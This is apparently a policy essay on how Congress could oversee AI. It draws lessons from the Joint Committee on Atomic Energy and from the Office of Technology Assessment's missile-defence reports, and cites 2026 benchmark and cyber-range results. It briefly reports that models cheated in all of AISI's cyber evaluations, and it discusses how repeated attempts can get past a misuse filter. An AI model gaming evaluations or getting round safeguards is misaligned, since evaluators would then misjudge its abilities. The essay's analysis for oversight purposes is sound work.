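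A less obvious risk is the one the Joint Committee faced over weapons, when the people it oversaw supplied most of its facts. AI companies' briefings to congressional staff reflect the companies' interests. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts, but that its revenue strategy prejudices its views on the rules for selling chips. Congressional aides can allow for this bias if they have other experts to consult, but otherwise they may know a briefing is slanted without knowing by how much.

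Fellowships are one way to supply other experts. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places technologists in members' offices. Critics say too many of these programmes have links to the technology industry. A fellow whose salary comes from a donor with a stake in AI, or who hopes to work for an AI company in two years, might go easy on the industry without noticing.

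Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute defends fellowships, including those that industry pays for, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he thinks Congress should not need them, since it could "just hire" skilled people itself. The Joint Committee's experience supports both points, since it put industry executives on its expert panels but also had its own staff. Congress could reduce the risk from fellowships by requiring them to disclose their funders and by keeping fellows off bills that affect those funders. It would still need permanent staff who could tell when a fellow was wrong.

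### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that officials had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices working on the issue. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that a company circulating a bill is telling Congress what it is asking for, even if it would accept something stronger.

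Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic’s draft AI bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argued that the draft might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

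On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a much stricter outline, in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It has five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
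- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and loss of human control. The government could block a release, and also a company's internal training or use of a model, under a defined procedure.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
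- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. One version is a waiting period before a much more capable model could help to build its successors.
- Legislation would also moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and that David Sacks, co-chair of the President's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". Sacks meant rules that established companies want because their smaller rivals can't afford them. He argues that assessments and audits are fixed costs. If they came to $20 million for each model, a company that spends $2 billion on training would pay 1 per cent more, while a start-up that spends $10 million would pay three times as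 much as before.

The strength of Sacks's objection depends on which companies the law covers. Amodei's outline is about frontier models, so it would not apply to a firm adapting a small model for an insurance company's paperwork. If Congress drew the line carefully, most of the small firms Sacks has in mind would be exempt. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and alter. Sacks's objection would apply to a law that covered those models, though exempting them would miss a real danger.

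Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules strict enough to hurt its rivals, while critics of the October draft thought it wanted rules too weak to hurt itself. Some of the November proposals would clearly burden Anthropic, especially giving the government power to block its training. Others might help it. A limit on how fast the whole industry advances would tend to protect whoever was ahead when it took effect, and Anthropic is among the leaders. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, favours regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

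Congress can use Amodei's proposals without deciding whether he is sincere. In 1957 the AEC and the power companies badly wanted Price-Anderson, and Anderson used that to get safety requirements the AEC did not want. Several AI companies now say they want legislation too. A committee could take the parts of their proposals it found useful, add provisions the companies had left out, such as legal protection for employees who talk to Congress, and see whether the companies still supported the bill.

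### National leadership as a mission

The goal most likely to shape AI oversight as the atomic mission shaped the Joint Committee's is keeping the United States ahead of China in AI. It appeals to members of both parties, and even advocates of slowing down accept some version of it. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and gives this as one reason he thinks a pause would be undesirable. Stanton reports that he would combine domestic regulation with strict controls on chip exports to China, so that American companies could go more slowly without losing their lead.

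This goal could narrow the questions a committee asks, as the atomic mission did. Members focused on leadership would tend to ask an agency why testing took so long, and seldom whether it had taken long enough. They would also depend on intelligence agencies and American AI companies to tell them how close China was, and the companies benefit if Congress thinks the race is close. No country ever finishes securing its lead, so a committee could always find a reason to put off a safety requirement.

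Congress is much less united about AI than the Joint Committee was about atomic energy. The committee had atomic energy largely to itself, and most other members of Congress had little interest in the subject. AI already concerns many committees, and the public has strong opinions about it. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that she expected them to regulate AI more actively than Republicans, whom she described as focused on its economic benefits. A single AI committee might not represent that disagreement if its leaders chose only members committed to winning the AI race.

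Congress could guard against capture when it chooses the committee's members and writes its duties. In 1974 it decided that one agency should not both promote nuclear power and regulate it. It could apply the same rule to itself by making one committee responsible for keeping the country ahead and another for overseeing safety, with both entitled to the same information. The two would argue, and bills would move more slowly than they did through the Joint Committee. But members with doubts about safety could raise them in a committee with staff and the power to call witnesses.

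## How the Office of Technology Assessment tried to stay neutral

If one committee promoted American leadership in AI and another oversaw safety, each would need facts that the other's witnesses had not shaped. OTA had to supply such facts to Democrats and Republicans, to both chambers, and to committees competing for the same bills. Any of them might try to cut OTA's budget if they thought it had taken sides.

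### Rules meant to satisfy both parties

The parties had equal seats on the Technology Assessment Board even when one dominated Congress, so neither could issue a subpoena alone. The Board approved each full assessment before OTA began it and again before publication. When a committee chairman requested a study, OTA also wanted the committee's senior minority member to agree to it, according to *Science and Congress*, The New Atlantis' history of the agency.

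*Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984) reports that Board meetings lasted less than an hour on average and that the Board usually approved the director's proposals by acclamation. OTA staff had already settled objections with the members' aides. This was efficient, but it meant the Board's public approval showed little about how closely anyone had looked at a study.

An assessment's advisory panel usually had 12 to 20 members, and as many as 100 outsiders might also review a draft. OTA's staff decided which criticisms to accept, but they had to send the director and the Board a memo describing the main ones and explaining their response.

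OTA did not require its panels to agree, but the National Academies, which also advise Congress, usually ask theirs for a consensus and specific recommendations. Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, later worked at the Academies and said they sometimes chose panels so that "there not be people who might have conflicting views". The Academies' approach produces clearer advice, but readers cannot tell how many qualified people would have disagreed.

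OTA refused to recommend any of the options it listed, which annoyed some members of Congress who wanted to know what to do. But to recommend one, OTA would have had to decide how much a cleaner river or a cheaper medicine was worth, and voters elect members of Congress to decide such things.

### Bimber's argument about rival masters

*The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (Bimber 1996) argues that whether experts become more partisan as they get closer to politicians depends on how many politicians they serve and whether those politicians are rivals. An adviser to a President serves one person, who can reward helpful arguments and ignore complaints from the other party. An agency of Congress serves many committees and both parties. If it helps one of them win an argument, it antagonizes another that also votes on its budget, so its safest strategy is to be useful to all of them and take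 no side.

*Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (2020), a study of advisory committees in the executive branch, offers some evidence for the first half of this argument. It found that administrations seem to rely more on outside panels at agencies whose career staff lean the other way politically, such as the Pentagon under Democrats and the Environmental Protection Agency under Republicans. An appointee who dislikes the staff's advice can look for different advisers. A committee chairman who disliked an OTA report could also look elsewhere, but could not replace OTA's staff without the help of rivals.

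OTA answered to both parties from the start, but in its first years several Board members still placed their own aides on its staff. Senator Edward Kennedy chaired the Board for its first two years and again in 1977. That May, OTA's director, Emilio Daddario, resigned abruptly, and newspapers reported that Kennedy had forced him out to make room for a longtime aide. Both men denied it. Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican, left the Board and complained that Kennedy had made it a "one-man operation".

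Daddario's successor, Russell Peterson, took away the Board members' power to place their aides at OTA. He recalled that one senator privately threatened to halve OTA's budget if he went ahead. Giving the parties equal seats on the Board was therefore not enough to make OTA neutral. It may even have encouraged patronage, since each member had some reason to tolerate the others' appointments. OTA also needed a director who controlled hiring and was willing to risk its budget.

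Peterson was a former Republican governor with strong environmentalist views, which his deputy thought interfered with objective analysis. He drew up a list of priorities for future studies, and Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah objected to one on population growth that mentioned contraception. Peterson resigned in early 1979. His successor, John Gibbons, went back to letting committees choose most subjects and refused to endorse legislation. OTA's reputation improved, which fits Bimber's argument, but the agency took several years and had one near-disaster before it learned the strategy.

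Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) argues that neutrality left OTA with few enemies but no constituency that would fight for it. Kunkle had warned in 1995 that an agency that avoids controversy to seem unbiased "risks becoming invisible", but OTA could not avoid controversy over missile defence.

### Carter's paper on missile defence, 1984

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan proposed a long research programme to eliminate the threat from nuclear missiles. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative, and its critics called it "Star Wars". OTA expected Congress to ask about it and hired Ashton Carter, a physicist who had worked for the agency, to study weapons that would destroy Soviet missiles from space with lasers, particle beams or fast projectiles. (Carter became Secretary of Defense three decades later.)

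Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, explains why directed-energy weapons would aim at a missile during its first few minutes of flight, while its engines are burning. The engines' heat makes the missile easy to find, and destroying it then destroys all its warheads. Later the missile releases up to ten warheads, perhaps with many decoys. But the defence has very little time, because the American MX missile burned for only about three minutes and the Soviet SS-18 for about five.

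The Soviet Union could shorten the time its missiles burned. Studies for the Defense Department found that a missile about the size of the MX could finish burning in less than a minute if it carried 25 per cent less payload. It would also burn out inside the atmosphere, where some of the proposed beams could not reach it. The Soviet Union could attack the defending satellites, shield its missiles, or build more of them. Carter thought these countermeasures generally needed only existing technology and would be fairly cheap, while nobody yet knew how to build the defence or what it would cost. The Soviet Union could also use bombers and cruise missiles, which a missile defence would not stop.

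A defence of cities must also meet a very high standard. If an enemy launched 5,000 warheads and the defence stopped 99 per cent of them, 50 would still arrive. Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation".

Carter treated a less-than-perfect defence differently. Suppose its purpose was to protect American missiles in their silos from a surprise Soviet attack. A defence that stopped half the warheads might be worth having, because the attacker would need about twice as many. But it might also end the 1972 treaty limiting such systems, give an advantage to whoever struck first, or lead the Soviet Union to build its own defence. Carter listed the goals and side effects and said that informed people disagreed about them, partly because they had different views of how nuclear deterrence works.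 He also pointed out that the administration had not said clearly which kind of defence it wanted.

### The Pentagon's objections and the outside reviewers

On 4 June 1984, William Taft, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked OTA to withdraw the paper. The Defense Department complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Experts from its missile-defence office and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory wrote detailed critiques, as did three outside scientists led by the physicist Robert Jastrow.

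Gibbons asked three people to examine the paper and the department's critiques: Charles Townes, a co-inventor of the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, who had run the Pentagon's research. They praised the paper and told him not to withdraw it.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published Warner's attack on OTA that November. Heritage had already taken a side in February, in *Space Weapons, The Key to Assured Survival*. Warner dismissed all three reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defence, but offered evidence only about Townes, who had publicly opposed Reagan's programme. He could have added that Carter's introduction thanks Kent for help with the research. The reviewers were well qualified, and two of them, a retired general and a former Pentagon official, had no obvious reason to embarrass the Defense Department. But Gibbons chose them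 himself and took their answers by telephone. Written reviews, including one by someone the Pentagon had picked, would have been more convincing.

Warner's complaints about procedure were stronger. Carter had co-chaired a forum on space defence for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the programme. OTA published his work as a "background paper", which did not need the Board's approval. The paper had no advisory panel and cost $29,700, which was $300 below the limit on what the director could spend without asking the Board. Senators Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, had asked OTA to publish it in time for a hearing. Board members received it on 23 April 1984, Pressler released it on 24 April, and Gibbons read long passages from it to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 25 April.

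Warner also thought the paper had revealed secrets. Before publication, an Army official told OTA that the draft contained sensitive material belonging to other offices, but OTA did not ask those offices to clear it. Carter argued in the introduction that the subject could be covered without classified detail, because the physics was well known and the weapons existed only on paper. OTA and the Pentagon later began drafting a standard clearance procedure.

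Although Carter's name was on the cover, many readers took the paper for OTA's official judgement. Some also ignored the difference between a perfect defence and a partial one. Warner cites John Anderson, a former congressman, who used the paper in the New York Times to argue that no strategic defence could work. Carter had not said that. A one-page summary agreed by a Board that included six Republicans might have made it harder to claim he had.

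### The reports of 1985 and 1988

The Board had ordered a full assessment of missile defence in March 1984, a month before Carter's paper came out. Warner counted about four critics of missile defence for every supporter on the assessment's advisory panel, which included Carter. Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska, the Republican vice-chairman of the Board, had already warned that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA by taking up such partisan subjects.

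Whether that panel was unfair depends on what balance means. If four in five physicists who had studied the problem doubted the programme, an evenly split panel would have misled Congress about expert opinion. If OTA had simply invited people its staff already knew, the four-to-one split was a sign of bias. The article *Fairly Balanced* argues that choosing advisers by political interest tends to politicise their advice, and recommends balancing social and professional perspectives instead. For missile defence, such a panel might include a laser physicist, a rocket builder, a general who had planned attacks and an expert on Soviet industry. Their disagreements would probably be more useful than a split between supporters and opponents of Reagan's programme.

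According to The New Atlantis, the 1985 report was more thorough than Carter's paper and more cautious in its conclusions, but it still offered the programme's supporters little hope. A third report followed in 1988. The full version, about 900 pages long, was classified, so the public could not read all the reasoning behind its conclusions. OTA found that a defence could destroy at best "a modest fraction" of the incoming missiles, and Democrats used this to argue for a smaller programme.

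In April 1988 Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, called OTA's work on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic member of the House, argued in 2016 that OTA had simply reported its honest view that the technology "wouldn't work as claimed". The Congressional Research Service quotes both without choosing between them. Another non-partisan agency, the Congressional Budget Office, was also criticised over SDI. Cooper (1992), who was then the programme's director, blamed a "flawed" analysis by the office for much of the misunderstanding in Congress in *Congressional Misperceptions and the SDI Battle of the Budget*.

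### Whether a correct finding can be neutral

Once a President had committed to missile defence, almost any finding about it would help one party. If neutrality meant helping both parties equally, OTA could have stayed neutral only by avoiding the subject or writing something too vague to matter. Either would have helped the administration, because Congress would have had to rely on the Pentagon's experts.

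A more useful test of neutrality is whether the agency would have published the opposite finding if the evidence had supported it. Outsiders cannot observe that directly, but they can check whether people who wanted a different answer saw the draft and got a written reply, and whether the agency chose its question before it knew the result. Carter's paper does poorly on the first check, and the 1985 report, which had a panel and a review, does better. The two reports reached broadly similar conclusions, which suggests that the hurried procedure in 1984 harmed OTA's reputation more than the accuracy of its findings.

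It was harder to be neutral about the standard for judging the defence than about the physics. Reagan had spoken of eliminating the threat, so it was fair to ask if that was possible. But his science adviser, George Keyworth, had said that a defence did not have to be perfect to discourage an attack. A report that began with Keyworth's goal could have used the same physics and seemed much more favourable to the programme. Ashton Carter reduced this problem by considering both goals, although newspapers were always more likely to report on Reagan's.

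### Other charges of bias

The journalist Donald Lambro criticized Kennedy's influence in his 1980 book *Fat City*. He wrote that many OTA studies dealt with Kennedy's special concerns, always agreed with his views, and were "not altogether objective". This criticism had some basis in the early years, when Kennedy chaired the Board and members' aides worked at the agency. By 1980, though, Peterson had ended the patronage and the Board had a different chairman. Republicans complained about several later reports on industrial policy, and Democrats disliked some on deregulation.

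Critics also objected to who chose OTA's questions. Democrats controlled the House from OTA's founding until 1995, so every House committee chairman who requested a study in those years was a Democrat. Even if OTA answered every question fairly, Congress could have ended up with more studies of the harm done by an industry than of the cost of regulating it. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was not surprised that Republicans suspected bias after so long in the minority. He concluded that both parties needed to supervise such an agency closely so that they shared the credit or blame.

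OTA had some protection against this. Republicans controlled the Senate from 1981 to 1987, so they chaired its committees and could request studies. They always held half the seats on OTA's Board. Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who sat on the Board, called OTA "one of the few truly neutral sources of information for the Congress" in 1995 (Graves and Schuman 2020, in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*). Grassley knew the agency far better than most Republicans, which makes his opinion valuable but unrepresentative. Many of his colleagues still resented the missile-defence reports, and their resentment counted against OTA in the debate that led to its closure.

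Richard Sclove, who wrote about OTA for the Woodrow Wilson Center in 2010, made a more basic objection. He said OTA had helped give the misleading impression that policy analysis can be objective, when framing and conducting any study requires value judgements. OTA's 1993 study of the drug industry is an example. Its advisory panel included economists, activists and drug company officials, and the report took no side on whether prices were too high. But it found that government laboratories had no way "to protect the public's investment" in developing drugs. That finding is factual, but it is a criticism only if the public ought to get something back for its money. Someone who thinks the government pays for research so that companies can use it freely would not see a problem.

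Representative Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat who wants to bring OTA back, offered one answer to this kind of objection when he said that debate should not start with an argument about "the laws of thermodynamics". He is right that some questions have answers that do not depend on anyone's values, but OTA still had to decide, as Sclove says, which of those questions to ask, which effects to count, and which options to list. An agency can't avoid these choices, but it can let both parties suggest additions before the work begins and explain its choices at the start of the report.

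### AI questions that resemble missile defence

The closest parallel in AI is judging whether a safeguard works. Suppose a company's filter blocks 99 per cent of requests for help with a biological weapon. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tries 200 times has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The filter would do badly against a determined attacker, but it might do very well against someone who tries twice and gives up. As with missile defence, the attacker can also adapt, and it matters which side can improve more cheaply. A report that "the safeguard fails" would be as easy to misuse as Carter's paper unless it specified whom the safeguard was supposed to stop.

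A similar question is whether AI models are close to gaining a dangerous ability. Supporters of strict rules have a reason to want a yes, and opponents a no. David Sacks and Dario Amodei, for example, might read the same test results and still disagree about next year's models. The physics of a burning rocket firmly limited what Carter had to consider, while a forecast about AI depends mostly on whether recent trends continue. But people can check a forecast for next year fairly soon, so an agency that published its forecasts with dates and probabilities would build a record that both parties could examine.

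Some AI questions are much less like missile defence. How many attempts testers gave a model, or whether a company reported an incident on time, is a matter of record. Most disputes mix the two:

| Question | What tests or records can settle | What remains a forecast or a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Do a model's filters prevent serious misuse? | How often skilled testers got past them, and how long it took | How hard real attackers will try, and how much risk is acceptable |
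| Will models soon do AI research without people? | Which research tasks current models complete alone | Whether progress will continue at the same rate |
| Should a company wait 90 days before a new model helps to build the next? | Which safety tests it could finish in that time | Whether the extra safety is worth the delay, and whether foreign rivals would wait |

### Reporting disagreement without hiding it

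Averaging the estimates of experts who disagree can produce a number that none of them believes. If six experts think there is an 80 per cent chance that a model will have some dangerous ability within a year, and six others think the chance is 10 per cent, the average is 45 per cent. A member of Congress who saw only that number would think the experts were unsure, when they were split into two fairly confident groups. The report should give all twelve estimates and explain what each group believes that the other does not.

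The analysts would then need to find out why the groups differ. They could ask each expert what result would change their mind. If both groups named the same test, Congress could ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to run it. If the experts agreed about the model but disagreed about how much risk was acceptable, no test would settle the disagreement, and the analysts should tell members in the report that the decision was theirs.

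Warner's 1984 attack on OTA included two useful proposals. He wanted panel members to be able to print dissents, and he wanted OTA to publish comments from any agency whose information it had used, as the General Accounting Office did. An agency tracking AI could print a company's objections next to its own reply, with a deadline so that the company could not delay the report. It should also say how many panel members signed a dissent and whether any had money at stake, because readers who see only the two opposing texts could mistake one dissent among twenty for a real split.

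Warner also wanted to let a panel veto all or part of a report it thought biased or inaccurate. Panelists who disliked a finding could then have kept it from Congress, and lawmakers would not have known that the experts had disagreed.

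## Whether assessment can keep pace with the technology

Panels, outside reviewers and Board approvals made the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA's) reports easier to trust, but they took time. A full study generally lasted 18 months to two years, according to a 1995 New York Times article cited by the Congressional Research Service, which knows of no definitive data. OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* gives one to two years. Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon professor, called slowness probably the most frequent criticism of OTA from both supporters and detractors. He wrote that some studies came out after Congress had already made the important decisions. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, granted in 2001 that a late report could have some intellectual value but said it did not help Congress do its job.

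Neither man gave a count of late reports, so "some" could mean a handful or a large share of them.

OTA's defenders replied that committees did not have to wait for the printed report, because the agency also testified, gave briefings and wrote memoranda and background papers. They also argued that some reports stayed useful, and Rush Holt said in 2006, eleven years after OTA closed, that many were "still useful today". Both replies are fair, but a memorandum does not get the review that a full study does, and a report that people still read in 2006 may have missed the vote it was meant for. Ashton Carter's paper on missile defence came out in time for a Senate hearing because it did not go through the panel or the Board, and OTA's critics held that against the agency for years. In OTA's early days, critics had also complained that it wrote too many short analyses.

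An encyclopedia article, *Office of Technology Assessment*, describes the agency as uneasily combining two functions, early warning and independent technical advice. Analysts can spend two years writing an early warning if they start soon enough, but they have to deliver advice on a bill before the vote, and a committee chairman often learns that a bill will move only shortly before it does.

The Joint Committee had less trouble with timing because it never stopped following its subject. When it questioned the AEC's fallout forecasts in 1959, it had already held hearings on fallout in 1957, so no one had to commission a study, recruit a panel or explain the subject from the beginning. (The committee's long attention to atomic energy also helped to turn its members into believers, so it had a cost.)

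### A study requested in March 2026

If a committee chairman had asked OTA in March 2026 whether AI systems could learn an unfamiliar task without instructions, the report would appear between September 2027 and March 2028 on OTA's usual schedule.

The best evidence that March was a new test, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of small games played on a grid of coloured cells. The player is given a few possible moves and must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people who are also new to the game. Human testers could solve every game, while frontier models scored below 1 per cent.

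Six months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard set-up the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted one preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent and 100 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

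The answer to the chairman's question therefore changed from "hardly at all" to "as well as people do, if it can retain its earlier reasoning", with at least ten months of the study left. Rather than publish the March score in 2027, the analysts would have rewritten the draft, probably more than once, and the panel and outside reviewers would have had to review each new version. When a subject changes this fast, careful review can delay a study even further.

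Scores on the previous test in the series rose about as fast. On 14 May 2025 the best score that *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists was 3 per cent, which its designers regarded as close to noise. Eighteen months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent. A study requested in May 2025 would have come out no earlier than the month of that second score.

These are puzzles, though, and the jump in scores may exaggerate the change in general ability. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks models did well on its first two tests partly because their training had included many similar puzzles, by accident or design. One Google model used the tests' colour numbering in its reasoning without being told it. The foundation tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by making every game different from the others and from existing video games.

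### Hacking tests, April to December 2026

Hacking is closer to what Congress would legislate about. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that they try to break into. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish.

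| AISI's report | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts; failed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system |
| A few weeks later | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | A newer version of Mythos Preview | Finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 |
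| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Broke into Zero Energy, a hardened network, in all 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs |

AISI had warned in April that undefended networks would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It spent five months building Zero Energy with a security company, did not deliberately leave a way in, and had Britain's National Cyber Security Centre review the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The result is limited because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them extra starting access, and nobody was defending the network. But an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt.

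AISI's forecasts went out of date as well. It estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over an 18-month study, a length that doubles every eight months grows almost fivefold, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about fourteenfold. A study that began in November 2025 and relied on the first estimate would have understated this length by a factor of three when it came out, even if progress had gone no faster than the February estimate.

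A legislature may also lose the chance to act on what it learns. Some developers publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Through most of 2025, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models at hacking. AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months for two recent open-weight models, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for another. If the gap holds, a skill that only one company's model had when a chairman requested a study would be free to download about a year before the study arrived. A rule about that company's releases would then no longer contain the skill. AISI cautions that the gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the big jumps of spring 2026.

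### What goes out of date

Test scores and rankings of models can go out of date within weeks. AISI's April finding that Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower held for about a month. The page that reported this also advised organisations to install security updates, control who can log in and keep thorough records of activity on their systems, which was still good advice in December.

Analysis of who is responsible also stays useful as the technology changes. When Congress decided in 1957 who would pay for a reactor accident, the answer hardly depended on which reactor design would succeed. If an AI system breaks into a hospital's network, the cost could fall on the hospital, the person who gave the instruction or the company that built the model. Analysts can work out how each choice would affect people's incentives without knowing which model will be involved. They can also identify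 which agency, if any, has the power to delay a release, and their answer will hold until the law changes.

Explanations of why a safeguard fails usually stay valid longer than measurements of how often it fails. In October 2026 AISI reported on developers who remove dangerous material from the training data of open-weight (downloadable) biological models. The filtering worked, but fine-tuning might undo it, because a user can train the finished model further on data that restores what the developer removed. That reasoning should also apply to next year's open-weight models, whatever the exact success rate turns out to be.

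Some conclusions seem durable but depend on what models can do at the time. A study in early 2026 might have advised against licensing because no model could get into a well-defended network unaided. That advice would have been out of date by December, but a reader in 2027 might not notice, because it would look like a judgement about policy alone. Analysts could avoid this by stating, next to each option, the condition it depends on and the test result that would change their minds.

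### Quicker forms of assessment

The German parliament kept its own equivalent of OTA, and Germany was one of the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, about six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Transformer attributes the speed to the surviving office. OTA's quickest assessments usually took about three times as long. German legislators may not have used the study, and it may not have gone as deep as an OTA assessment, but Germany at least did not have to set up an office first.

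Standing indicators, a few measurements that an agency repeats on a fixed schedule, are quicker still because readers can see a change without waiting for someone to request a study. AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. Congress could ask CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, for a similar report every three months.

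People who know how indicators can go wrong need to check them. Once every model scores 100 per cent, the score cannot show further progress, although other figures may. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat Zero Energy every time, but the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with the first, against 15.4 hours and $168 with the second. AISI has also found that raising a test's limit on computing power changes how capable the models look and how fast they seem to be improving. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations. Charts alone would not show any of this, so a committee would still need a page of explanation from the testers with each chart.

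Short updates on single events can fill the gaps between editions. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, found that the Chinese model trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. The word "preliminary" may not stop readers from treating that finding as final, since Carter's "background paper" label did little to stop newspapers from treating his work as OTA's verdict. An agency that publishes quickly should state on the first page how confident it is in a finding, and correct the finding there if it changes.

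Congress could also name in advance a result that would oblige a committee to hold a hearing. One possible wording is in OpenAI's internal rules, under which a model's hacking ability is "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. The rating also applies if the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached that level. In September it applied the rating, which meant extra safeguards before release, as SecurityWeek reported.

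A law that required a hearing as soon as a developer could no longer rule out the Critical level would have alerted Congress in August, about a month before the rating and more than three months before AISI published its Zero Energy results. Such a law would sometimes lead to a hearing about a model that turned out to be harmless, but that is a minor drawback. The greater weakness is that OpenAI wrote this threshold and decided when its model had crossed it. A company facing a compulsory hearing would have a reason to rule out the Critical level sooner. Congress could also let a CAISI finding trigger the hearing, but neither trigger would catch a danger that nobody had thought to list.

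None of these forms is quick when started from scratch. AISI published its Zero Energy results 18 days after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra, but it already had the staff, access to the model and a range that had taken five months to build. OTA recruited a new panel for each assessment. A permanent AI panel whose members already knew the earlier drafts could review a ten-page update in a week or two, though the agency would have to replace some members regularly to keep the panel from settling into one view.

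### Whether Congress is the slower part

A two-year study does not hold up a law that takes Congress ten years to pass. Senator Bartlett introduced his bill for a congressional science office in August 1963, and Nixon signed the OTA law nine years later. Four two-year studies, done one after another, could have been finished in that time.

But Congress can also move quickly. It passed the first Atomic Energy Act within a year of Hiroshima. Anderson introduced his reactor safety bill in March 1957, and Eisenhower signed the combined law on 2 September. An 18-month study begun when Anderson introduced the bill would have appeared a year after the signing. Evidence was most useful in the few months when the AEC needed Price-Anderson badly enough to accept conditions, and nobody could have scheduled those months.

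Congress's two-year terms make this worse, because bills that have not passed by the end of a term lapse. An 18-month study that a chairman requests on the first day arrives with six months left. If the request comes more than six months into the term, the report goes to the next Congress, which may have different chairmen and a different majority. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a nearly 270-page draft framework for frontier models. An OTA-style study requested that month would arrive between December 2027 and June 2028, but their Congress ends in January 2027.

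State legislators had introduced 1,346 AI bills across 48 states in 2026 when Transformer counted them. The total shows that many people are already drafting rules with whatever information they have, though it is a poor measure of how fast states legislate because most bills never become law.

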